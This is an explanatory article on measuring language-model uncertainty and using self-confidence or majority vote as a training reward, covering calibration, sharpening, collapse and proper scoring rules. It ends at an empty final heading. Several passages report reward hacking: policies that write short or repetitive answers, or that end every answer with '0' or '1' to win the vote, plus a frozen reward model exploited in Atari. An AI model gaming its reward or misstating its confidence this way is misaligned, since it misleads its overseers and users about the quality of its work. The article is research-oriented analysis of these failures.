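# Risks of letting a model's self-reported uncertainty steer its own training

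## How a model's uncertainty is measured and fed back into training

Uncertainty quantification, a field of statistics and machine learning, estimates how likely a prediction is to be wrong, as when a weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Developers do this for language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and write text, by recording the probability the model gave each word it produced or by asking the model how sure it is. For a long time, these scores mainly helped people decide whether to rely on an answer. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys a newer practice in which software acts on the score directly. High uncertainty may trigger a web search, lead the software to use more computation on a question, or change the reward the model gets in training. When the score is used in training, its errors affect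 the model, which then produces the next score.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in what is being predicted, and more data cannot reduce it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model that has to state the probability of heads for a fair coin. No further context or training data would allow a better answer than 50%. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. For example, if a model splits its probability between 1931 and 1934 as the year a bridge opened, a single document would settle the matter. The distinction matters for training because more coin tosses cannot improve a model's prediction once it has reached 50%.

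The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Somebody who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict the toss better than chance, so the same uncertainty may be aleatoric in one model of the situation and epistemic in another (*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, 2025). Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argue in *Position* (2025) that the published definitions contradict each other. They also cite measurements in which, across a wide range of methods, estimates of the two kinds ranked cases in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 (1 would be identical order). A system that estimates the two separately may therefore still be unable to tell them apart.

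### Five estimates and who computes them

In practice a system has to work with a number that somebody, or some program, can actually compute. Five such numbers recur.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. *Entropy* measures how widely probabilities are spread. The formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which gives a result in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely. Suppose a model would answer an arithmetic problem with 12 with probability 0.6, 15 with probability 0.3 and 20 with probability 0.1. The three terms are 0.442, 0.521 and 0.332, so the entropy is about 1.30 bits, against a maximum of 1.58 for three answers. Anyone running the model with access to its probabilities can calculate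 this, as the training program can during training. They can also calculate the probability of a whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. Each added token can only lower the product, so long answers tend to score low just because they are long. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) therefore uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

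Someone without access to the probabilities can ask the model the same question repeatedly. *Agreement*, or self-consistency, is the share of the samples that give the most common answer. Ten samples from the model above might split 6, 3 and 1, for an agreement of 0.6. Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one, and agreement is a coarser measure than entropy. Changing the split to 6, 2 and 2 leaves agreement at 0.6 but raises entropy to 1.37 bits. Both measures depend on what counts as the same answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so counting them as different answers overstates the uncertainty. Entropy and agreement are both *internal confidence signals*, which a program calculates from the model's output probabilities or repeated samples instead of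 asking the model to report them.

Measuring *disagreement in an ensemble* requires several models, which a developer typically trains on the same task from different random starting points. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) gives the usual formula as the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question. If each gives both answers 50%, the average prediction and each model's own prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. If one gives yes 100% and the other gives no 100%, the average is still 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own prediction has zero entropy, so the disagreement is 1 bit. The average prediction has the same entropy in both cases, so its entropy alone cannot show whether the uncertainty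 comes from noise or ignorance.

But a deployed language model normally has a single set of parameters. Lin and colleagues note that the formula then returns zero and counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even where it comes from missing knowledge. Researchers use substitutes instead, such as an ensemble of small add-on modules for one shared model. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict on the opposed pair of models. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, the uncertainty is maximal if measured by disagreement, and nearly minimal if measured by how many models remain plausible.

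*Prediction error* is the difference between what a model predicted and what then happened. For example, a robot's model may predict the next camera image, and the training program records how much the actual image differs. Because the error can be calculated only after the event, it measures surprise. Designers use it as a stand-in for uncertainty because they assume that a model errs most where it has learned least. This assumption fails for random events such as coin tosses, which continue to produce errors however long the model trains.

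*Stated confidence* is a probability or phrase in which the model says how likely it is to be right, such as "80%" or "probably". It requires almost no extra resources and works through any chat window. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the numbers tend to be too high, particularly in models trained to follow instructions. Software outside the model calculates the other four estimates from the model's behavior, whereas stated confidence is part of the model's output. Training can therefore change it like any other sentence, with or without changing the answer it accompanies. Lin and colleagues caution that reports that are accurate on average may still not reflect the model's internal state in a given case.

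### Calibration and its measures

These numbers are of little use unless they are related to how often the model is right. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy, so 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right. The same test applies to agreement between repeated answers, or to a token probability, when it is read as the chance of being correct. Neither is guaranteed to pass, since a model can, for example, give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten.

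Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with 90% confidence, of which four are right, and five with 50% confidence, of which two are right. *Expected calibration error* is computed by sorting the answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here both gaps are 0.10 (0.9 against 0.8, and 0.5 against 0.4), so the error is 0.10. The *Brier score*, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. The four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each, the wrong one contributes 0.81, and the five answers at 50% contribute 0.25 each. The total is 2.10, so the Brier score for the ten answers is 0.21.

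If the model instead states 60% for every answer, six of the ten are still right, so its expected calibration error is zero, but its confidence no longer helps anyone pick out which answers to trust. The Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.24. Lin and colleagues explain the difference with a standard decomposition of the Brier score: miscalibration, minus *resolution* (how well the confidence separates easy cases from hard ones), plus a base-rate term that depends only on overall accuracy. The original reports give 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21, and the uniform 60% gives 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A developer who judged training by calibration error alone could therefore get a perfect result from a model whose confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is harder to get a good Brier score with uninformative confidence. The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that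 a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, so it is a candidate for a training reward as well as a measure.

Another weakness of expected calibration error is that it depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and this choice can change which of two methods scores better. The gaps in real systems can be much larger than in this example. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration errors of up to 44% in the uncertainty expressions of five commercial language models.

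### From the estimate to training and back

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a *policy*, a rule for choosing outputs or actions. When the policy is a language model, it typically writes several answers to one question, a program gives 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, and the training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. In group relative policy optimization, a popular algorithm that *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes, an answer's *advantage* is its difference from the average divided by the group's standard deviation. The update changes the model's parameters to make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable, within a limit on how strongly one update can push. Correct answers get the largest advantages when they are rare. For example, *Group Adaptive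 Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the plain difference from the average, which gives a lone correct answer among eight an advantage of 7/8, but each of seven correct answers only 1/8. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

There is a formula for where such updates lead when the objective also penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. In the form that He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) use in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, if p is the probability that the policy gives a rewarded answer, then updates with a fixed reward carry it toward

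p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A single update goes only part of the way. With p = 0.6 and β = 1 the destination is 0.80, and this holds wherever the reward comes from.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed training agents with a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human feedback what people want and then supplies the rewards. They hoped the reward model would also provide a good estimate of its own uncertainty. During training, this estimate would help choose which situations to ask people for feedback on. Where uncertainty was large, the agent could defer to a human or fall back on cautious behavior. They added that handling unfamiliar situations reliably would require better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could provide at the time.

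Training has since come to use uncertainty in many more ways, but they all follow the same loop. A program estimates the model's uncertainty, and a decision rule uses the estimate to choose, for example, whether an answer earns a reward, an example enters the training set, a question gets more computation, or a case goes to a person. That choice determines what data, reward or computation the model receives. An update then changes the model's parameters accordingly, the changed model yields a new estimate, and the loop repeats. A reward completes the loop at every training step, while a confidence threshold in a finished product completes it only if the developer later trains on the results.

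The arithmetic problem above shows how the circuit can change an estimate. The policy answers 12, 15 and 20 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the training program has no answer key and rewards whichever answer most samples give. With β = 1, updates with that reward move the probability of 12 from 0.60 toward 0.80. When it reaches 0.80, agreement is 0.80 and entropy has fallen from 1.30 to 0.88 bits. The model has become more certain by both internal measures without receiving any new information about the problem, and the same would have happened if the right answer were 15. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that control mechanisms can amplify even unintentional estimation errors, for instance when badly calibrated scores shift a weighted vote toward wrong answers.

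### Three ways for the estimate to go wrong

Before training in that example, an agreement of 0.80 may well have corresponded to an 80% chance of being right. Training then raised agreement directly, and the correspondence broke down. Optimization can make a signal like this less informative whenever it changes the signal without changing whatever made it informative. This can happen without any cheating, in which case an investigator would find only that the signal's correlation with correctness weakens as training goes on.

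*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. Leike and colleagues reproduce a clear case from Atari video games, in which experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. During training, the reward model rated the agent's performance increasingly highly while its actual game score plummeted. Uncertainty estimates also have exploitable flaws. If the reward is the raw probability of a whole answer, short answers have an advantage regardless of their content, and a policy can collect more reward by writing less. The policy doesn't have to represent the flaw for this to happen, as long as some of its samples happen to benefit from the flaw and the updates make such samples more frequent.

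A model might also misreport what it knows. People do this routinely; Ulmer and colleagues note that a speaker may understate or overstate confidence to influence the listener. A model that professed doubt about questions it gets right every time, or high confidence where its repeated samples disagree, would suggest the same behavior. Only this failure requires something like intent, in the sense that the report departs from the information available to the model because of the effect the report has. An inaccurate confidence score does not by itself establish such intent. A model that picked up an assured tone in training, without better information to support it, is simply miscalibrated. To show misreporting, an investigator needs a second measure of what the model knows, obtained by some means other than asking it.

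## Using the model's own confidence or self-agreement as the reward

Reinforcement learning normally requires an answer key for mathematics problems and tests for programming problems. These are expensive to prepare, and nobody can prepare a key for a question that nobody has solved. Several groups have therefore trained language models on questions alone, replacing the key with a measure of the model's own confidence and leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, justify this on the grounds that models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems and that their more confident answers are more often right. But because the model now supplies both the answer and its score, an update can raise the score either by improving the answer or just by making the model more confident in it.

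### Rewards that need no answer key

The table gives five such rewards. T is the number of tokens in an answer, V the vocabulary size, pₜ(j) the probability of token j at position t, and yₜ the token the model wrote there.

| Reward | Score for an answer |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | −(1/TV) Σₜ Σⱼ log(V·pₜ(j)) |
| Negative token entropy | (1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ pₜ(j) log pₜ(j) |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) |
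| Sequence probability | Πₜ pₜ(yₜ) |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among the samples, otherwise 0 |

Self-certainty measures how far the model's probability distribution is from one that makes all tokens equally likely, using an average *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (a measure of how far apart two distributions are). Every token in the vocabulary counts equally in the sum, so the score depends heavily on how close to zero the model puts the probabilities of unlikely tokens. Self-certainty can therefore rank two predictions by confidence in the opposite order from entropy, which is lower when the model is more confident. For example, suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. A model that gives one token 85% and the others 5% each has an entropy of 0.85 bits and a self-certainty of 1.30 bits. A model that gives two tokens 49.9% each and the other two 0.1% each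 has a higher entropy, 1.02 bits, but also a higher self-certainty, 3.48 bits.

Under the *majority-vote reward*, training treats the model's most common final answer, called a *pseudo-label*, as correct. If ten samples split 6, 3 and 1, the average reward is 0.6. Each of the six majority samples gets an advantage of 0.4 and each of the other four gets −0.6, whether the majority is right or wrong.

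*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that using self-certainty, negative token entropy or average log-probability as the reward lowers the entropy of a simplified policy in which every option has its own adjustable score. With self-certainty, an update changes an option's score in proportion to p − 1/V, where p is the option's probability and V is the number of options. The score therefore rises for any option that already has more than an equal share of the probability.

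### What confidence rewards improve

Intuitor, a method by Zhao and colleagues, uses self-certainty as its only reward. They trained models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, sampling seven answers per problem. For the 3-billion-parameter model, they report the following percentages of correct answers.

| Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
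|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, and the other two test programming. Zhao and colleagues describe Intuitor's mathematics results as matching those from the answer key, although they are two to three points lower. Intuitor is well ahead on programming, which none of these runs trained on. The researchers attribute this lead to Intuitor's reward, which covers the whole reasoning process instead of only the final answer.

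The model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. A jump of that size, from questions without answers, can hardly be new mathematical knowledge, and the untrained model had mostly produced repetitive text. Better presentation accounts for some gains of this kind. Zhang and colleagues, in the *No Free Lunch* experiments, sorted the MATH500 answers of Qwen2.5-3B by correctness and by format. After 20 training steps with an internal reward, the number of right answers in the required format had risen from 260 to 288, but the number of right answers in any format had gone from 291 to 289. The model had learned to put its answers where the grading program could find them. After 40 steps the total was down to 261. (The paper's text gives 235, which in its own breakdown is the number of wrong answers.)

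They also counted words such as "but" and "wait", which a model uses when it reconsiders its reasoning. In Qwen3-1.7B, the frequency of these words fell by more than a third over 80 steps. The researchers suggest that the reward first reduces needless hesitation, so the model finishes within the length limit, and later stops it from reconsidering a wrong first idea. Models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions gained little, presumably because they had less needless hesitation to begin with.

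Zhao and colleagues also claim that self-certainty resists reward hacking when it is computed *online*, by the current policy instead of a frozen copy. This is partly plausible, because a policy can learn to exploit the fixed flaws of a frozen scorer, as the Atari agent of Leike and colleagues did with a frozen reward model. An online scorer changes during training, but nothing ties those changes to correctness. Computing the signal online may delay failure, but other groups have found that it does not prevent it. In the *No Free Lunch* runs, accuracy generally improved for about 20 steps and then declined, in some cases to below its starting level. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried online self-certainty on several models in mathematics and science, and performance collapsed in every setting. Even a model with extra mathematical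 training, which stayed stable under majority vote, broke down after roughly 200 steps of self-certainty.

### The pull toward the first majority answer

He and colleagues explain the gains and the failures by a single mechanism, *sharpening*: training makes the model's existing preferences more extreme. They derive it for majority vote from the formula for the destination of an update. An ideal update multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty. It leaves the other probabilities alone and then rescales them all to add up to 1. The rescaling divides everything by the same number, so it cancels out of the odds, p/(1 − p), of the majority answer:

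new odds = e^(1/β) × old odds.

This formula does not take correctness into account. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer with probability 40%, the right answer with 35% and various others with 25%, and suppose e^(1/β) is 2, which makes β about 1.44. The odds of the wrong answer start at 2/3 and double with each update, so over four updates its probability rises from 40% to 57%, 73%, 84% and then 91%. The right answer keeps its ratio to the other losing answers and falls from 35% to 5%. The wrong answer won because it started five percentage points ahead, and agreement between samples, which began at 0.4, now indicates near-certainty.

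He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 100% if the majority never changes and every update makes some progress. In the ideal case, each update eventually multiplies the remaining gap to 100% by e^(−1/β). They checked the assumptions by training separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 samples per step. The leading answers started with 7% to 15% of the probability, never lost the lead, and had more than 98% after 50 steps.

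Ordinary training draws far fewer samples, eight in their main experiments, and with eight samples from the model above, the right answer would win the majority vote fairly often. Chance can therefore decide which of two close answers takes over, though both are unlikely to survive. The derivation also measures the penalty from the current policy at every update. If the penalty always referred to the original model and the majority answer stayed the same, the wrong answer in the example would stop at 57%. The penalties used in practice are too weak for this limit to help much. Intuitor's β was 0.005, which would make the multiplier e^200 with a majority-vote reward, so in practice the small size of each step slows the process down.

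The theorem concerns majority vote, but He and colleagues extend the analysis to the confidence rewards, which also sharpen the initial distribution. To test this, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems for 100 passes, with average log-probability as the reward. They periodically checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. Training on a single problem mostly made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred. In 22 runs, the answer stayed right or stayed wrong as the model's certainty grew. It changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one.

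### Early gains and later collapse

Reinforcing a model's most common answers helps if those answers are mostly right. In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority vote as the reward in one run and the answer key in another. On three competition tests, the majority-vote run at first matched or beat the other. Then its reward kept climbing while its test accuracy fell, and its rewards agreed less and less with those an answer key would have given. This is *collapse*, a stage of training in which a model's answers become nearly deterministic and its accuracy falls while the internal reward stays high. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of samples, but nearly every setting eventually degraded. Even when they combined the most stable choices,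 the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

The way a run failed depended on the reward:

- Sequence probability led to very short answers, as its bias against length would suggest.
- Negative token entropy and average log-probability led to repetition. Both are averages over tokens, and a model can improve an average by padding its answer with text that is easy to predict.
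- Self-certainty and majority vote declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

The short answers and the repetitive answers are examples of reward hacking, since each exploits a flaw visible in the reward formula. The slow decline looks more like the reward becoming less informative, since training raises agreement without adding any information about correctness.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) had described the same rise and fall a year earlier. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with additional mathematical training, by rewarding it for matching the majority answer among 32 samples. On MATH and on old problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the results were comparable to training with true answers. On the harder DAPO problems, accuracy rose just as fast at first, peaked after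 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of what training with true answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. A second model, with 14 billion parameters, also collapsed on DAPO. All the training runs in this literature use open models of about this size or smaller, so they don't show how long a frontier model could train this way without collapsing.

Training on a small set of problems can avoid collapse. He et al. trained for 600 steps on subsets of DAPO and saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistent reward hacking with 512 or more. Shafayat et al. likewise trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without losing accuracy. Their explanation is that with only a few problems, the samples soon agree, so every advantage becomes zero and training stops. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the samples still disagree, so training keeps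 pushing the model toward some general way of making them agree. He et al. add that the run on 32 problems moved the model only half as far from its starting point as the run on 512. The method is therefore safer for adapting a model to a short test than for training it at scale.

Results also depend on the starting model. Rahman et al. saw lasting improvement under majority vote only in models with extra mathematical training. Majority vote had failed on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, but it worked after they trained the model further on mathematical text and written-out reasoning. He et al. used this dependence as a diagnostic. They ran majority-vote training with aggressive settings on seven models and counted the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards agreed with the answer key. This took between 14 and 195 steps, and the models that took longer also gained more from training with true answers.

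Shafayat and colleagues tried three precautions. Stopping early worked, using a held-out 1% of the DAPO problems with their true answers to detect when accuracy had peaked. Training on the easiest third of the problems also worked, at least within their computing budget, although the average reward soon reached about 0.9 and left the model little to learn. They also took all the pseudo-labels from the original model before training began, which kept training stable and did about as well as fresh votes. These frozen labels differ from the frozen scorer that Zhao and colleagues warn against, because a frozen scorer judges whatever new text the policy produces, while the policy can't influence a label stored in advance. Other fixes add a second model, rephrased questions or an outside check.

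### Correct working, then the answer 0

A model can maximize the majority-vote reward without doing any mathematics. If it answers each question correctly 80% of the time, its average reward is 0.8, but if it answers 1 to every question, its samples always agree and its average reward is 1.0. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving one identical response to everything is an optimal policy under this reward. After 1,200 steps on DAPO, their model was doing a version of this, responding to every question with some incoherent tokens and the final answer 1. The vote counts only final answers, so the reward did not discourage the incoherent text.

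The clearest case comes from Rahman and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority vote as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model still reasoned sensibly. It correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose should be dissolved in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also correctly derived τ₀/k as the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque τ₀ and a friction torque of k times the speed, but again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward of 1.0 because all the other samples had also ended in 0.

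This result rules out the explanation that the model had forgotten how to solve the problems. Its final answers had stopped following from its working. The result also shows how misleading self-agreement can become as a measure of confidence, since these answers score as high on it as possible. Reward hacking explains the result without any intent to mislead, and the model was never asked how confident it was, so the experiment gives no reason to say that it knew the answer and concealed it.

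### Why wrong votes can still push the right way

Sharpening leaves some results unexplained. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong and trained on those. Soon every pseudo-label was wrong, yet scores on two competition tests rose. In another experiment, they trained on single problems whose highest-scoring sample was usually wrong, and the model's answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. If training only made the model more likely to repeat its existing answer to each question, training on wrong answers should not have led to these improvements.

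Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue against analysing one question at a time, because a training step adds up the updates from a whole batch of questions and applies the total to parameters they all share. They estimate that, with 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. So a wrong label hardly affects its own question, and the harm depends on whether the errors from many wrong labels add up.

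The effect of wrong labels depends on whether their errors point in the same direction. Suppose each of 256 questions pushes the parameters one unit in a useful common direction, and 100 wrong labels each add an error of five units. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum grows with the square root of their number, reaching √100 × 5 = 50 units against a useful push of 256. If they all point the same way, they add up to 500 units, which is more than the useful push. A larger batch helps only when the errors point in unrelated directions, because the useful push then grows in proportion to the batch while the total error grows with its square root. When the errors share a direction, both grow in proportion to the batch.

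Wilson and colleagues tested which case applies by computing *gradients*, the directions in which a reward pushes the parameters, for five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored the same responses once by majority vote and once by the answer key, then compared gradients using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Most of each gradient is specific to its question, so even two answer-key gradients have a cosine well below 1 if they come from different questions. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two answer-key gradients from separate halves of the questions had a cosine of 0.371, two majority-vote gradients 0.352, and one of each 0.360. Dividing 0.360 by √(0.371 × 0.352) removes the noise from the choice of questions and gives 1.00. The corrected cosine was between 1.00 and 1.01 for all five models, and each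 95% interval included 1. On average, majority vote therefore pushed each model in the same direction as the answer key.

The errors showed no common direction. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between the answer-key updates for two questions was 0.022 where the majority was right. The average between errors was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a purely random reward. In the first training batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the majority-vote update still raised the estimated chance of a right answer on 82% of them.

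Wilson and colleagues ran a control experiment to separate the effect of the number of reward errors from the effect of their structure. They first flipped some of the true rewards between 0 and 1 at random. If each flip happens with probability ε, a reward r becomes (1 − 2ε)r + ε on average. Subtracting the group average removes the constant, so the expected update keeps its direction and only shrinks, to 40% of its size when ε is 0.3. Measurements on Qwen3-1.7B-Base agreed. The corrected cosine was 1.01 with 20% of the rewards flipped and 1.04 with 30%, though at 30% the noise was too large for a confidence interval. They then flipped the same shares by a common rule, choosing the longest correct and the shortest incorrect responses. The cosine fell to 0.29 at 20% and to −0.13 at 30%, where the update pointed slightly away from the right direction.

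Rahman and colleagues offer some support from full training runs. They replaced part of an answer key with the model's own most frequent wrong answers, the sort of errors a majority vote makes. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the key wrong. Llama models got worse when 50% or more of it was wrong, so this tolerance too depends on the starting model.

Confidence rewards do less well in the gradient comparison because they favor a certain kind of response on every question, and that preference is a direction shared across questions. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the Intuitor reward had a corrected cosine of 0.90 with the answer key, which rose to 0.97 after Wilson and colleagues removed the influence of answer length. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same adjustment raised it from 0.54 to 0.96. Zhao and colleagues had chosen self-certainty partly because earlier work reported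 that it had little bias toward long answers, but these figures suggest that length matters a good deal in some models. On the two Llama models, the cosine was below 0.8 even after the adjustment.

Majority vote is a worse reward than an answer key, even when every update is in the right direction. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward on the same questions. Before training, the most common of 64 sampled answers was right on 74.7% of the MATH500 problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 77.2% with majority vote and 84.5% with true answers. Majority vote improved the accuracy of single answers much more, by about 24 percentage points. It mainly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting. Doubling the batch did not clearly close the gap to the answer key, so leftover noise within each step is probably not the cause.

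### Whether the two accounts can be reconciled

The sharpening and cancellation accounts are mostly compatible because they describe different effects. Sharpening is the effect of a question's own votes on the model's answers to that question, and is clearest when the model trains on that question alone, whereas cancellation describes what happens when one model trains on many questions. Wilson and colleagues found that, of 66 difficult test problems where the majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 training steps, nearly three times the rate expected from resampling alone. None of those problems was in the training set, so training on some questions changed the answers to others, which He and colleagues also saw on a smaller scale.

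The accounts also cover different stretches of training. The gradient measurements cover 20 steps of 256 questions each, or 5,120 questions. The DAPO run of Shafayat and colleagues, at 16 questions a step, peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differ, but the gradient measurements seem to end at about the point where problems begin. They cannot show that majority vote is safe over a long run, and Wilson and colleagues do not claim that it is.

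Their criterion suggests how a run might get from one regime to the other. A model that answers 0 to everything makes the same mistake on every question, so its errors do not cancel. Early on, the wrong majority answers differ from question to question and do little harm. If one stock answer then starts to win the vote on many unrelated questions, the errors acquire a common direction, each update strengthens it, and a larger batch does not help. Wilson and colleagues' data show a faint sign of this build-up. Over nine steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than random errors would, though much more slowly than the useful part of the updates.

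Wilson and colleagues expect majority vote to fail when training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate, but He and colleagues went through 32 problems hundreds of times without a collapse. The samples probably came to agree before many errors had accumulated, which stopped the updates. Results on frozen labels also conflict. Shafayat and colleagues found them stable and about as effective as fresh votes, but Wilson and colleagues found that at step 20, labels from the original model delivered only 63% of the useful part of the update, against 98% for current votes. A developer may have to accept slower learning to get a target that the policy cannot move. None of these groups has measured the direction of label errors while a run collapses, which would show whether shared errors cause the collapse or only appear after it begins.

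## Rewarding a stated confidence for being accurate

An answer key is a training target that the policy cannot change, unlike a majority vote. But the usual reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ignores the model's stated confidence. Several groups therefore have the model write a probability after its answer and base the reward on both. Unlike self-certainty or majority vote, this reward penalizes confidence in a wrong answer. However, the model produces the answer as well as the probability, so it can easily make its stated confidence accurate by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong.

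### Guessing and overconfidence under a correctness reward

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly scores 0.1 on average by guessing and nothing by admitting it doesn't know, so it does better to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare such models to students facing hard exam questions. They argue that training and evaluation both reward guesses over admissions of uncertainty, and they want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that developers already compete on. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) consider a quiz that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If t is 0.75, a wrong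 answer scores −3. A model with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 if it answers. With a 70% chance, its expected score is −0.2, so it does better to abstain.

A correctness reward also does not train a model to state its confidence accurately, since the stated number does not affect the reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, 2026) used a correctness reward to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on BigMath, a large set of mathematics problems. Afterwards the model got 95% of the easiest third of the test problems right and 32% of the hardest third, but its average stated confidence was 99% on both.

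The model was already overconfident before reinforcement learning, when it stated 95% confidence on average and was right 25% of the time. The gap narrowed during training as accuracy rose. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. Training with a correctness reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, reduced the model's expected calibration error there from 0.53 to 0.37. On six datasets it had not been trained on, however, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 because the model became more confident while its accuracy barely changed.

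### Why the true probability is the best report

It takes one line to check that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, under which the true probability is the best report. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

A lower score is better, and the report affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p. With p = 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for a report of 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%.

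The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between report and outcome, its expected value at p = 0.7 would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. That rule would teach a model to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

The *logarithmic score* is also proper. It is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a confident error has no upper limit, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1.

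Damani and colleagues argue that a predictor with limited information or computation can be uncertain about an answer the model has already written, even though that answer is either right or wrong. In practice, p is the share of right answers among cases that the model cannot tell apart. The argument also assumes that the reported confidence affects only the score, which is false if, for example, the model gets help when it reports low confidence.

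### How a training algorithm can undo the rule

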